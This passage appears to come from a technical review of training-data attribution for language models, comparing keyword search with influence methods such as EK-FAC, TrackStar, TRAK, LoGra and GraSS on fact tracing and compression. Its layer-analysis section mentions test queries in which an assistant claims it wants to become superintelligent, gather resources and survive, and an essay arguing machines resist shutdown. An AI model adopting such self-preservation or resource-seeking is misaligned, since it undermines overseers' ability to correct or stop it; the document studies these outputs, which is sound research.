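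The effect is clearer across languages. Grosse and colleagues took the ten English sequences with the most influence on the shutdown query and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of it. They did the same for a query about the composition of water. The English sequences had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. A filtered pool for a Korean query would contain hardly any of these sequences, because they share almost no tokens with it. So the filter probably excludes the fewest influential sequences in small models, where full influence is also easiest to compute. The paper doesn't report the pool's recall, so the size of the loss is unknown.

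Keyword scores also ignore word order, which strongly affects influence. One training sequence, with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations, had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. Placing each translation before its English sentence reduced the influence to 0.030 but would not change the TF-IDF score. Letting the reversed text through the filter does less harm than missing an influential sequence, since the influence calculation can still rank the reversed text lower.

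The researchers considered the keyword-filtered pool the better choice for checking whether a model had copied a passage from its training data. A copied passage should share many words with the output, so a keyword search should find it. They found no clear case of copying in the assistant's ordinary responses.

### Query batching

A training sequence's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so many queries can share one pass over the training data. Grosse and colleagues used this method, called query batching, for most of their experiments, which let them search unfiltered data instead of the keyword-filtered pool. They first computed and stored H⁻¹q for every query. Then they computed each training sequence's gradient once and took its dot product with every stored vector.

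Query vectors take a lot of memory because each has one entry for every weight it covers. The researchers compressed the part for each weight matrix to rank 32, writing it as a sum of 32 products of a column and a row. For a matrix with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this takes 32 × 5,000 = 160,000 numbers instead of 4 million.

A query's raw gradient compresses well because it is a sum of one rank-one matrix per token, so the gradient for a 30-token query has a rank of at most 30. Dividing by the EK-FAC curvature removes this limit, but the result was still close to low rank. On the 52-billion-parameter model, scores for the shutdown query computed with rank-32 vectors were highly correlated with scores from the uncompressed ones. Grosse and colleagues plot the Pearson correlations for several queries and ranks without giving the values in the text, and describe the error at rank 32 as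 negligible. This compression let them hold hundreds of queries in memory at once.

Anthropic's researchers searched at least 10 million sequences, or about 5 billion tokens. They call this a fraction of the pretraining corpus without saying how large a fraction, and acknowledge that they probably missed sequences more influential than any they found. If the corpus had a trillion tokens, the search would have covered 0.5% of it.

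Query batching also took more computation than filtering for a few hundred queries, because the ten million training gradients it required would be enough for 1,000 keyword pools of 10,000 sequences. Its advantage is that a representative sample isn't biased toward sequences that share words with the query. The sample will miss almost all of the most influential sequences in the corpus, but those it finds should be typical of the kinds of text that influence the model.

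This matters less when many sequences have similar effects than when a few are responsible. Ruis and colleagues searched 5 million documents sampled from across pretraining and found that the total influence of the top documents varied more between factual questions than between arithmetic and algebra questions. They infer that, for facts, whether a sample contains the important documents depends more on chance.

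Scoring the same documents for every query also makes the queries comparable. Ruis and colleagues correlated influence scores across all 5 million documents and found that a document's influence on one mathematical question often predicted its influence on another that used the same method with different numbers. This was true for three of the four combinations of model and task. With a separate keyword pool for each question, they couldn't have told whether the pattern came from the model or the keyword search.

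### What restricting influence to some layers would hide

Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, its score is a sum with one term per layer:

influence ≈ Σ q_ℓᵀ (H_ℓ + damping)⁻¹ r_ℓ, summed over layers ℓ

Grosse and colleagues measured how influence was distributed across the layers, counting only the MLP weights. They took the 500 most influential sequences for each of 50 queries on the 52-billion-parameter model and divided the layers into nine blocks. On average, each block contributed about the same amount, so using only the last block would leave out roughly eight ninths of the score.

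This seems to conflict with the finding by Ran and colleagues that gradients are far larger at the output layer than elsewhere. Part of the explanation is that EK-FAC divides by curvature. If every gradient in a layer were ten times as large, the products of query and training gradients and the curvature would both be 100 times as large. The researchers also set each layer's damping to a tenth of its average curvature, so the size of the gradients cancels out completely.

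The even average hides large differences between kinds of query:

| Kind of query | Where influence was concentrated |
|---|---|
| Simple facts, such as what water is composed of | Upper layers |
| Memorised quotations, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina* | Upper layers |
| Arithmetic and programming | Middle layers |
| Translation from English to Mandarin | Middle layers |
| Role-play as an AI with its own goals | Mostly middle, with some in lower and upper layers |

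The researchers reranked the 10,000 most influential sequences from the original scan using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers, to see what a restricted search would return. For the inflation query, the top sequence by the upper layers explained how India measures retail inflation with its Consumer Price Index, and the top sequence by the lower layers reported the latest US figures for the index. The top sequence by the middle layers was a list of economic indicators, including the trade deficit and consumer confidence, that did not mention the Consumer Price Index.

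In another query, an assistant is asked about its goals and says it wants to become superintelligent and gather resources "in order to survive and thrive". The most influential sequence for the upper layers was a management text about companies that learn fast enough "to survive and thrive". For the middle layers, it was an essay arguing that a machine with a goal would resist being switched off. The lower layers gave a high influence score to a passage about fake video that happened to contain the word "superintelligent".

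Someone who used only the last layers would miss the essay about machines that resist shutdown, and might conclude that the model was repeating phrases from business writing. The middle layers gave the most abstract matches, but the upper or lower layers would be better for finding where the model learned the term "Consumer Price Index". Nobody retrained the model to check which sequences mattered most.

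The experiment probably understates how much the choice of layers matters, because every candidate had high influence over all the MLP layers combined. A sequence with strong influence in the middle layers and opposing influence elsewhere might not have been among the 10,000 candidates.

Layers chosen from a small model's results may also be the wrong ones for a large model. In the 810-million-parameter model, influence was again concentrated in the upper layers for queries about facts and quotations, and in the middle layers for translation. But arithmetic and programming queries showed no clear pattern, and the query about becoming superintelligent no longer fitted the pattern for role-play.

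## Fact tracing: text search compared with influence over a whole corpus

A candidate pool is safe only if the search that builds it finds the training examples that affect the model. Factual knowledge is a good test of this because people can check whether a passage states a fact without running the model. In fact tracing, researchers take a fact that a language model has stated, such as the country a college is in, and look for the training passages responsible. Text search is very good at finding passages that state the fact, but other passages often affect the model more.

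### The first benchmark

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced the task in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples made from Wikipedia sentences in TREx, an existing dataset that records which facts each sentence states. For queries, they used facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, so the fine-tuning data should contain the source.

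Scoring every example with gradients would have taken too long. For each query, they therefore scored only a candidate set made up of:

- every example that states the fact
- the 100 examples that BM25 ranked highest
- 100 random examples with the same answer
- 100 other random examples

The main measure was the reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first sentence that states the fact. If that sentence comes fourth, the score is 0.25. The mean over all queries was 0.78 for BM25, which doesn't use the model. TracIn reached 0.49 with checkpoints from fine-tuning and 0.62 with checkpoints from pretraining. Similarity between the model's internal representations reached 0.64, and the best combination of the two methods reached 0.68. The combination roughly matched BM25 on the share of correct sentences in the top ten, at about 61%.

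These figures come from settings that favour the model-based methods. Akyürek and colleagues used the layers that worked best for each method, which for both was the embedding layer alone. They also scaled every gradient to length 1. Without this scaling, TracIn's best result would have been 33 points lower.

### How the candidates shaped the result

The candidate set contains every correct sentence but only a few hundred wrong ones, so a method's reciprocal rank can't be lower on it than on the full training set. BM25's score is essentially the same on both, because the candidate set includes all the wrong examples it ranks highest. A method that scores below BM25 on the candidate set would therefore also do so on the full training set, but one that scores above BM25 might lose its lead when it has to rank every example.

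Suppose a method ranks 1% of wrong examples above the first correct one. If there are 300 wrong examples, the correct one ranks fourth and the method scores 0.25. If there are 19.6 million, about 196,000 rank above the correct one and the score is practically zero.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found such a fall with TRAK, the attribution method from Park and colleagues. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per query and 0.001 when it had to rank all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences in their version of the dataset. They attribute the fall mainly to TRAK's lack of length scaling and to its correction for the model's confidence, which it applies to whole examples instead of single tokens.

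### Saturation

Akyürek and colleagues suggest that influence methods did badly because of saturation. If a model already predicts a fact well at the first checkpoint, its loss on that fact is close to zero, and so is the gradient. This would explain why checkpoints from pretraining worked better than those from fine-tuning. The model may have nearly learned even the facts it got wrong before fine-tuning, since mT5's pretraining data included Wikipedia.

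A small query gradient can't change the ranking by itself, because it shrinks every score for that query by the same factor. The ranking gets worse if the gradients of the examples that state the fact shrink more than those of other examples, or if what remains of the gradient is mostly noise.

To test the explanation, Akyürek and colleagues made up 5,000 entities, with names such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and 50,000 facts about them that the model could not have known. The mean reciprocal rank was now 1.00 for TracIn and 0.88 for BM25, and the share of correct sentences in the top ten was 99.5% for TracIn and 52.0% for BM25. However, they had also varied the names and wording so that queries shared fewer words with the training examples, which hurts BM25 whether or not saturation matters. They also used a small candidate set again, so TracIn's perfect score is only an upper limit.

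### TrackStar

Chang and colleagues pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of English web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. For each of 5,415 facts, they scored every passage in C4 instead of only a candidate set. A typical query is "Carleton College is located in the following country:", followed by "USA". They used the correct answer in the query even for the 1,592 facts that the model got wrong.

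Their method, TrackStar, compares a query with a training passage as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for each, using all parameters except the token embeddings. For the query, only the tokens of the answer count.
2. Divide each entry by that parameter's typical gradient size, which the optimiser has tracked during training. This stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating.
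3. Compress the gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
4. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R records how the compressed gradients vary together and stands in for the Hessian. Applying this to both gradients puts R⁻¹ between them, as in the influence formula.
5. Scale both results to length 1 and take their dot product.

In step 4, R mixes gradients from the training passages with gradients from the queries, so anything that all the queries share, such as the wording of the prompt, counts for less. On the Wikipedia sentences, this raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.295 to 0.365. Mixing requires a set of similar queries, so Chang and colleagues used training gradients alone for other tasks.

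Step 5 keeps the size of a passage's gradient from raising its score, so TrackStar doesn't estimate influence as the formula defines it. Storing the compressed gradients for C4 takes 87 terabytes, but every later query can reuse them.

### Stating a fact and changing the model

Chang and colleagues used two kinds of test to compare TrackStar with BM25 and Gecko. Gecko is a text embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

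**Finding the fact.** The measures are the mean reciprocal rank and the share of queries with at least one passage in the top ten that states the fact. For C4, another language model labelled each passage as stating the fact or not. A manual check of 200 of these labels found 13% false positives and 11% false negatives.

The tail-patch test trains the finished model for one step on a single retrieved passage and measures the change in the probability of the correct answer. The score is this change in percentage points, averaged over the top ten passages and all queries.

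| Method | Reciprocal rank, Wikipedia | Tail-patch, Wikipedia | Reciprocal rank, C4 | Fact in top ten, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31 | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | +0.35 | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.300 | +0.71 | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90 | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11 |

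(The Wikipedia dot product omits step 2, and the C4 one includes it.)

BM25 and Gecko were much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model more than twice as much. Failure to find the fact doesn't explain the search methods' lower tail-patch scores, because when Chang and colleagues trained on the Wikipedia sentences that TREx lists as stating each fact, the probability rose by only 0.52 points. TrackStar kept its lead on the tail-patch test with two other wordings of the prompts.

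The ordinary dot product did worse than BM25 even at finding passages that change the model, especially on C4, where it tended to pick long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. The test may exaggerate this failure because it trains the model on one passage at a time. The optimiser, Adafactor, normally limits the size of each update, so a large gradient adds little to the effect of a passage trained on alone. A large gradient would matter more in ordinary training, where each step averages over 1,024 sequences.

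Many of TrackStar's top passages seem to affect the model's guesses in general. For the query that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor called Alemayehu Mariam. For a query about a Dutch writer's native language, it gave the writer's birthplace as Amsterdam. For a query about the origin of Disneyland's name, it was about Gerlaw City, "named after Robert Gerlaw". Some results were noise, such as a podcast about comics returned for a query about the city where Cadillac began.

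### What a text-search pool would keep

If the aim is to find passages that state a fact, limiting the search to a BM25 pool loses little. BM25's top ten passages out of 365 million included one that stated the fact for 84.5% of the facts, and a larger pool would do so for at least as many. Reranking the pool by influence could make the result worse. Akyürek and colleagues effectively tested this, since their candidates included BM25's top 100, and TracIn's ranking was worse than BM25's.

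Tail-patch scores give a rough comparison of how well each method finds passages that affect the model. On C4, the top ten passages from BM25's keyword search had 39% of the average effect of TrackStar's top ten, and the top ten from Gecko's embeddings had 26%. On the Wikipedia sentences, the figures were 46% and 34%. Using embeddings instead of keywords would therefore not have improved a pool of ten passages.

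These percentages compare the effects of the retrieved passages and don't measure recall, the share of TrackStar's top passages that another method also finds. BM25's list could have 39% of the effect of TrackStar's because the two share four equally strong passages and BM25's other six do nothing, or because they share none and all ten of BM25's have a moderate effect. Chang and colleagues don't report where TrackStar's top passages rank in BM25 or Gecko, so we can't work out how many of them a pool of 1,000 or 10,000 candidates from either method would contain.

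TrackStar's passages suggest what a pool would miss. For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten stated the fact. About another 40% matched at least part of one of the fact's names, and the rest matched neither name. A search that returned only passages stating the fact would miss about 60% of the top ten. BM25 could also find passages with one matching name, but only a very large pool would include a particular passage that mentions, say, the United States. Passages with neither name could enter the pool only by sharing other words with the prompt, as the one about Gerlaw City does.

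Anders and colleagues measured 28% recall for BM25 pools covering 1% of the data, which on C4 would be 3.65 million passages. This is the closest guide to recall on C4, but the actual figure could be higher or lower because their queries were not specifically about facts and they used a different influence method.

The loss may also depend on model size. TrackStar's reciprocal rank rose with model size and the amount of training, so the passages that influence better models are more likely to state the fact. Anthropic's 2023 study found less word overlap in larger models, which is compatible with this result because a passage can state a fact in different words.

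### Removing passages and retraining

The tail-patch test measures what the finished model would learn from training on a passage again. A passage that taught the model a fact early in training might have no effect the second time, which is another form of saturation. The test's results should therefore be compared with those from retraining.

*LoRIF* found that tail-patch scores rose and fell with the linear datamodeling score across attribution methods, except for representation similarity. This supports using the tail-patch test for gradient methods, but less so for embeddings. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checked the test by retraining without the examples that each method selected. Removing the examples selected by the paper's own gradient method raised the loss more than removing those selected by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar.

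Park and colleagues had earlier tested the effect of removing training examples from Akyürek's Wikipedia data. Removing the examples TRAK selected lowered accuracy on the queries by 34%, compared with 10% for those BM25 selected and 12% for those that state the facts. They concluded that tracing a fact and tracing a behaviour are different tasks, but noted that the dataset may contain errors.

Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 facts and eight retrained models for each gradient method. They removed 11,522 examples each time, which is the number that state any of the 50 facts:

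| How they chose the examples | Average share of each fact's examples removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts (points) | Fall on other facts of the same kind (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples that state the facts | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| TRAK | 13% | 8 | 4.2 |
| Gradient dot product | 8% | 7 | 3.1 |
| EK-FAC | 17% | 30 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, 1 − p factor removed, top ten tokens | 28% | 46 | 13.9 |

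EK-FAC selected few of the examples that state the facts, yet removing its selections did two to three times as much damage as removing BM25's. Removing them also did more damage to other facts of the same kind, which fits Chang and colleagues' finding that many influential passages affect general guesses. But standard TRAK and the gradient dot product did no better than BM25, so influence scores don't always predict the effect of retraining better than text search does.

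TRAK's fall of 8 points is much smaller than the 34% that Park and colleagues reported. Yu and colleagues computed the scores from one model instead of averaging over ten. Without the 1 − p factor, TRAK's selections lowered accuracy by 40 points. Yu and colleagues also measured each fall from the accuracy of models retrained on all the data, which got only 86% of the 50 facts right, whereas Park and colleagues measured from the original model's 100%. If retraining alone lowered accuracy as much in Park and colleagues' study, it could account for all of the 10% and 12% falls.

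Sindlinger and colleagues describe similar evidence for grammar, from a 2026 study by Dai and colleagues of 15 grammatical patterns. The study looked for influential sentences that did not contain the pattern in question, which a text search for the pattern would have missed. Removing these sentences lowered accuracy on the pattern more than removing the same number of random sentences.

### When text search wins

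Recent benchmarks differ on whether BM25 or influence is better at finding the source of a fact, and much of the difference comes from how many words the query shares with its source. *FASTTRACK* (2024) found that BM25's precision and recall fell sharply when the text was paraphrased. BM25 can also return a passage that contradicts the query. For a claim that a company's network reached more than 100 million people a month, BM25's second result gave the figure as over 95 million.

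Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, replaced names in the passages that support each fact with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that matching words would be less help. They then measured the share of supporting passages in the top 50:

| Method | Pythia, 1B parameters | Llama 3.1, 8B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 30.5% | 31.3% |
| Representation similarity | 37.6% | 62.5% |
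| Gradient dot product | 46.6% | 22.6% |
| Gradient cosine | 49.3% | 62.6% |

BM25's mean reciprocal rank on the larger model was still 0.83, so it usually ranked one supporting passage at or near the top, but it missed most of the others. A pool good enough for showing a user one source may therefore be a poor starting point for measuring influence. Representation similarity did as well as gradient cosine on the larger model, so a pool built from the model's representations would have kept far more supporting passages than a BM25 pool of the same size.

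Yu and colleagues' invented facts produced the opposite result. One set of documents described functions that always return the same value, and another gave rules for sorting objects. BM25 found all or nearly all of the right documents in both sets, even with decoys in the data, because each function and rule had distinctive words. Standard influence methods got worse as more documents stated the same fact. When the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Removing the 1 − p factor and counting only the top ten tokens gave EK-FAC perfect recall on the functions but only 0.55 on the sorting rules.

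A BM25 pool would have lost almost nothing in that benchmark, but the benchmark defines the right documents as those that state the fact. Yu and colleagues' retraining experiment on Wikipedia facts shows that such documents can influence the model less than others that BM25 ranks lower.

When the goal is only to choose useful training data, the difference between the methods can be small. Jiao and colleagues selected pretraining data for a billion-parameter model and tested it on seven benchmarks. At the later of two training stages, average accuracy was 50.26% with data chosen by either BM25 or gradient cosine, and 49.83% with random data. The gradient method took 11 times as much computation.

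## Compressing gradients from the whole network instead of choosing layers

TrackStar could search 365 million passages because it stored a short summary of each passage's gradient, taken from nearly every layer. Such summaries are usually made by random projection, which is the main alternative to choosing layers. Every parameter contributes to the summary, so the errors come from noise rather than missing layers.

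### How random projection works

Giving each parameter a random sign, +1 or −1, multiplying each entry of the gradient by its parameter's sign and adding up the results reduces the gradient to one number. Repeating this with k different sets of signs, using the same sets for every example, turns each gradient into a list of k numbers. Multiplying two gradients' lists entry by entry and averaging the products gives an estimate of the gradients' dot product.

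For example, (3, 1) and (1, 2) have a dot product of 5. If the two signs agree, the sums are 4 and 3 (or −4 and −3), and their product is 12. If the signs differ, the product is −2. Both cases are equally likely, so the average is 5. The average equals the dot product for any two gradients. Terms that pair a parameter with itself contain its sign squared, which is always 1, so they add up to the dot product. Terms that pair two different parameters are as likely to be added as subtracted, so they cancel out on average.

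A single set of signs is off by 7 in this example. The typical error shrinks with the square root of k, so 100 sets would give 5 ± 0.7.

Keeping one parameter at random and doubling its contribution gives 6 or 4. These estimates also average 5, and they are much closer to it. So random selection can be more accurate than projection when many parameters contribute similar amounts to the dot product, although it does badly when a gradient is concentrated in a few parameters.

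Projection makes scores less accurate when k, the number of values kept per gradient, is small. For two gradients of length 1, the typical error in their dot product is about 1/√k, or 0.03 when k is 1,000. In a search of a million unrelated examples, nearly 800 will score above 0.1 by chance, enough to hide an example whose true score is 0.1.

### TRAK: projecting every parameter

TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced, projects the gradient of the whole network, usually to between 4,000 and 20,000 numbers. It treats the network as a logistic regression whose input features are these projected gradients. For one trained model, the score is

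score = φ_queryᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_train × (1 − p)

Here φ is the projected gradient of the model's log-odds for an example's correct class, and p is the probability the model gives to the training example's correct label. ΦᵀΦ is the sum of each projected training gradient's outer product with itself, and is used in place of the Hessian. TRAK averages the scores over several models, each trained on a random half of the data.

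The table gives linear datamodeling scores and computing times on one GPU. Datamodels are scores fitted directly to the outputs of thousands of retrained models.

| Task | TRAK | TracIn | Influence functions | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 0.271 (20 min) | 0.056 (60 min) | 0.037 (20,000 min) | 0.199 (2,500 min) |
| Question answering, BERT-base | 0.416 (640 min) | 0.077 (284 min) | 0.114 (18,000 min) | 0.344 (176,000 min) |
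| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.188 (2,920 min) | 0.008 (76 min) | 0.037 (over 100,000 min) | 0.145 (525,000 min) |

The influence functions in this comparison used only the last layer, because adding layers made the calculation diverge or run out of memory. They also differed from TRAK in other ways, so the gap between the two methods doesn't show how much leaving out the other layers mattered.

Park and colleagues tested this more directly by running TRAK on the last layer alone, averaging over 100 models. The score fell by 62% to 71%, from 0.516 to 0.198 on CIFAR-2 (the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10), from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.589 to 0.195 on question answering. Part of the loss may come from using fewer numbers, since BERT-base's final representation has 768 entries and TRAK normally uses 4,000 for question answering.

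TRAK's accuracy also depends on (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹, the 1 − p factor and averaging over many models, not just on projecting the whole network. Without (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹, its score on CIFAR-2 fell from 0.499 to 0.056, the same as TracIn's. Without the 1 − p factor it fell to 0.391, although removing that factor had helped Yu and colleagues trace facts. With one model instead of 100, TRAK scored 0.096. Someone with only one finished model can't average over many, but saved checkpoints are a good substitute for separately trained models. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from five training runs scored 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate models.

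The projection itself can also take a lot of memory. For a model with 300 million weights, storing the random signs used to compress each gradient to 1,024 numbers would take more than a terabyte, so TRAK generates them as needed.

### LoGra: projecting each layer's inputs and errors

Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, introduced LoGra, which compresses gradients without first computing them in full. It covers the linear layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters. For each token, a layer's gradient is the product of its input and its error signal. LoGra projects each of these to, for example, 64 numbers, multiplies them to get a grid of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, and adds up the grids for all tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the projection matrices take up about 1 GB, compared with 128 TB for an ordinary projection of the same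 size.

Choe and colleagues used LoGra to search a billion tokens of web text for the sources of Llama 3 8B's outputs. At the fastest rate they measured, it would take about 59 hours on one GPU to save the compressed gradients, which filled 3.5 TB. Scoring all the text for 256 queries would then take under two hours. EK-FAC would take 11,300 hours, because it has to recompute the training gradients for each small batch of queries. LoGra scored text about 6,500 times as fast as EK-FAC with 256 queries at a time, but only about 130 times as fast with four.

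On three small networks, LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC in removal tests and on the linear datamodeling score, but clearly better than TRAK, gradient dot products and representation similarity. TRAK had only one trained model to work with in these tests. *LoRIF* gives figures for GPT-2 small:

| Method | Storage | Linear datamodeling score | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 2 GiB | 0.394 | 20 hours |
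| LoGra | 575 GiB | 0.312 | 211 seconds |
| LoGra | 144 GiB | 0.214 | 56 seconds |
| LoGra | 36 GiB | 0.137 | 16 seconds |
| Projected dot product | 575 GiB | 0.058 | 210 seconds |
| Representation similarity | 0.3 GiB | 0.010 | 0.15 seconds |

Even the largest LoGra projection scored a fifth lower than EK-FAC. Neither paper uses influence computed from the last layer as a baseline. Choe and colleagues argue that a subset of layers can't capture a training example's overall influence, but their evidence comes from earlier studies.

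They also tried replacing the random projection with the directions in which a layer's inputs and errors vary most. They reasoned that damping already reduces the contribution of directions with little curvature, so leaving those directions out should do little harm. The change improved results on two image networks but worsened them on GPT-2, so they used random projection for the large models. The damping argument doesn't support random projection as well, because random directions don't tend to follow the sharpest curvature.

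### GraSS: selecting coordinates or projecting all of them

Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025), in *GraSS*, compared projection with simply keeping some of the gradient's entries, or coordinates. They tested four ways of reducing a gradient to k numbers:

- **Random mask:** keep k coordinates chosen at random from the whole network and ignore the others.
- **Learned mask:** give each coordinate an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, and train the weights so that dot products of the weighted gradients correlate with those of the full gradients. A penalty pushes most weights toward zero. Keep the k coordinates with the largest weights.
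- **Sparse projection:** give each coordinate a random sign and add it to just one of the k numbers, also chosen at random. Every parameter still contributes, but each needs only one addition.
- **GraSS:** apply a mask that keeps many more than k coordinates, then use sparse projection to reduce them to k numbers.

They computed scores for the first three networks below with TRAK, using ten trained models, and for GPT-2 with layer-by-layer influence on the linear layers. For GPT-2, k is the number kept per layer, and the masks choose inputs and outputs separately. With k = 256, for instance, the random mask picks 16 inputs and 16 outputs and keeps the 256 weights that connect them. The linear datamodeling scores, based on retraining with 50 random halves of the data, were:

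| Network | Numbers kept | Random mask | Learned mask | GraSS, random mask | Sparse projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST (0.11 million parameters) | 2,048 | 0.380 | 0.388 | not tested | 0.417 |
| | 4,096 | 0.405 | 0.416 | not tested | 0.428 |
| | 8,192 | 0.432 | 0.437 | not tested | 0.436 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-2 (4.8 million) | 2,048 | 0.369 | 0.371 | 0.412 | 0.413 |
| | 4,096 | 0.412 | 0.402 | 0.436 | 0.450 |
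| | 8,192 | 0.424 | 0.429 | 0.455 | 0.475 |
| Music Transformer, piano music (13.3 million) | 2,048 | 0.128 | 0.143 | 0.284 | 0.306 |
| | 4,096 | 0.146 | 0.160 | 0.324 | 0.353 |
| | 8,192 | 0.147 | 0.159 | 0.341 | 0.386 |
| GPT-2 small, Wikipedia text (124 million) | 256 per layer | 0.103 | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.124 |
| | 1,024 per layer | 0.148 | 0.162 | 0.178 | 0.190 |
| | 4,096 per layer | 0.239 | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.239 |

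On GPT-2, LoGra scored 0.119, 0.182 and 0.234, about the same as sparse projection. Hu and colleagues don't report error margins, so differences of about 0.01 may be noise.

Random masks did surprisingly well on three of the four networks. On ResNet-9, a mask of 8,192 coordinates, or 0.17% of the parameters, scored 89% as high as a projection of the same size. On GPT-2, the largest mask matched projection. But on the Music Transformer, masks scored less than half as high as projection, and doubling the coordinates from 4,096 to 8,192 made no difference.

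The Music Transformer results also show that the number of contributing parameters can matter more than how many numbers are stored. Every method in the bottom row for that network stores 8,192 numbers per example, but the score rose from 0.147 when only 8,192 parameters contributed to 0.341 when GraSS used 524,288 and 0.386 when all 13.3 million contributed. Hu and colleagues don't explain why this network needs so many parameters, but perhaps a few of them dominate its dot products.

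Learning which coordinates to keep made little difference, between −0.012 and +0.015. One reason may be that the mask is trained to reproduce plain gradient dot products, while the final scores also use curvature, so the coordinates that work best for the dot products may not work best for the scores.

Hu and colleagues did not test a subset concentrated in one layer, so they can't show directly that spreading the coordinates over the network is better. Park and colleagues' last-layer test, also with ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2, allows an indirect comparison. The last layer kept 38% of full TRAK's score, while in the GraSS tests a random mask of only 2,048 coordinates kept 89% of the score from a projection of the same size. The two studies used different numbers of trained models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a spread-out subset is better for this network. On the Music Transformer,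 however, a random mask kept only about 40%, so spreading the subset out doesn't guarantee a good result.

The advantage of masks is speed. Compressing the Music Transformer's gradients took about 0.5 seconds with a random mask, 2.7 with GraSS, 21 with sparse projection and between 101 and 270 with the projection method TRAK normally uses. On Llama 3.1 8B, the version of GraSS for linear layers compressed gradients about 2.7 times as fast as LoGra. But most of the time is spent computing the quantities the gradients are built from, so the whole process was only about 17% faster, taking 32 hours instead of 38 for a billion tokens.

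At that scale, there is little evidence that the method is accurate. Hu and colleagues show one example, in which the prompt "To improve data privacy" retrieved a passage about jailed journalists that mentioned news sites' privacy policies. After removing outliers, they picked the most relevant passages from the top ten.

### Storing more coordinates less precisely

If storage grows in proportion to the data, a trillion tokens would need 3.5 petabytes at LoGra's rate. *LoRIF* reduces this by compressing the training gradients with the low-rank method that Anthropic's 2023 study used for query gradients. That study used rank 32, but *LoRIF* usually uses rank 1. At rank 1, a 64 × 64 grid takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096.

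On GPT-2 small, LoRIF scored 0.207 with 17 GiB of storage, nearly matching LoGra's 0.214 with 144 GiB. LoRIF projected gradients to a much larger grid than LoGra did, but stored only a rough approximation of each one. With 511 GiB it reached 0.343, higher than LoGra but still below EK-FAC. Retraining OLMo-3-7B was impractical, so the methods were compared by tail-patch score. LoRIF scored 0.99 percentage points with 647 GiB, and LoGra scored 0.55 with 1,639 GiB.

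LoRIF also predicted the effect of removing single examples slightly better than LoGra. In a test with 1,024 training examples, the average rank correlation with the effects of actual retraining was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra. Each effect was averaged over 50 pairs of training runs.

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* reduces precision further. Its method stored less than 16 KB per example and reproduced reference influence rankings about as well as other compression methods that used over 100 times the storage. At that size, ten million training examples would fit in 160 GB.

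### Why a projected Hessian gives different scores

Random projection preserves the dot product of two gradients on average, but influence also puts H⁻¹ between them. TRAK, LoGra and GraSS all invert a projected version of the curvature, so their scores don't average to the full influence. Suppose H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], as in the earlier worked example, and both gradients are (1, 1). Full influence is 2/3. Projecting each gradient onto a single vector of two random signs gives a score of 2 × 2/6 = 2/3 if the signs agree and 0 if they differ. The average score is 1/3, half the correct value, even though the projected dot product averages to its correct value of 2.

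Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that, without damping, a projection can reproduce influence for all examples only if the number of values it keeps, k, is at least the rank of the curvature matrix. In a large network, that rank is usually close to the number of training examples, so such a projection would barely compress the gradients.

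Damping makes the problem much easier, because directions with curvature far below the damping value barely affect the score. The required k then depends on the effective dimension:

effective dimension = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + damping)

For example, with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 and a damping of 1, the effective dimension is 0.99 + 0.50 + 0.01 = 1.5 instead of 3. In experiments with 5,000 training examples, setting k to between 10 and 100 times the effective dimension was enough to approach the best linear datamodeling score.

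According to the theory's guarantees, halving the approximation error takes four times as many numbers with an ordinary projection, but 16 times as many when inputs and backpropagated errors are projected separately, as in LoGra. Projection can also add error for new queries, because part of a query's gradient may lie in directions where the training gradients have no component. That part doesn't affect full influence, but projection mixes it with the rest.

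Heavy damping makes the full influence score easier to reproduce but removes curvature information that may help predict retraining. The approximation error was therefore lowest with strong damping, while the linear datamodeling score was usually highest with moderate damping. Tuning a compression method only to match the full influence score could make it worse at predicting the effects of retraining.

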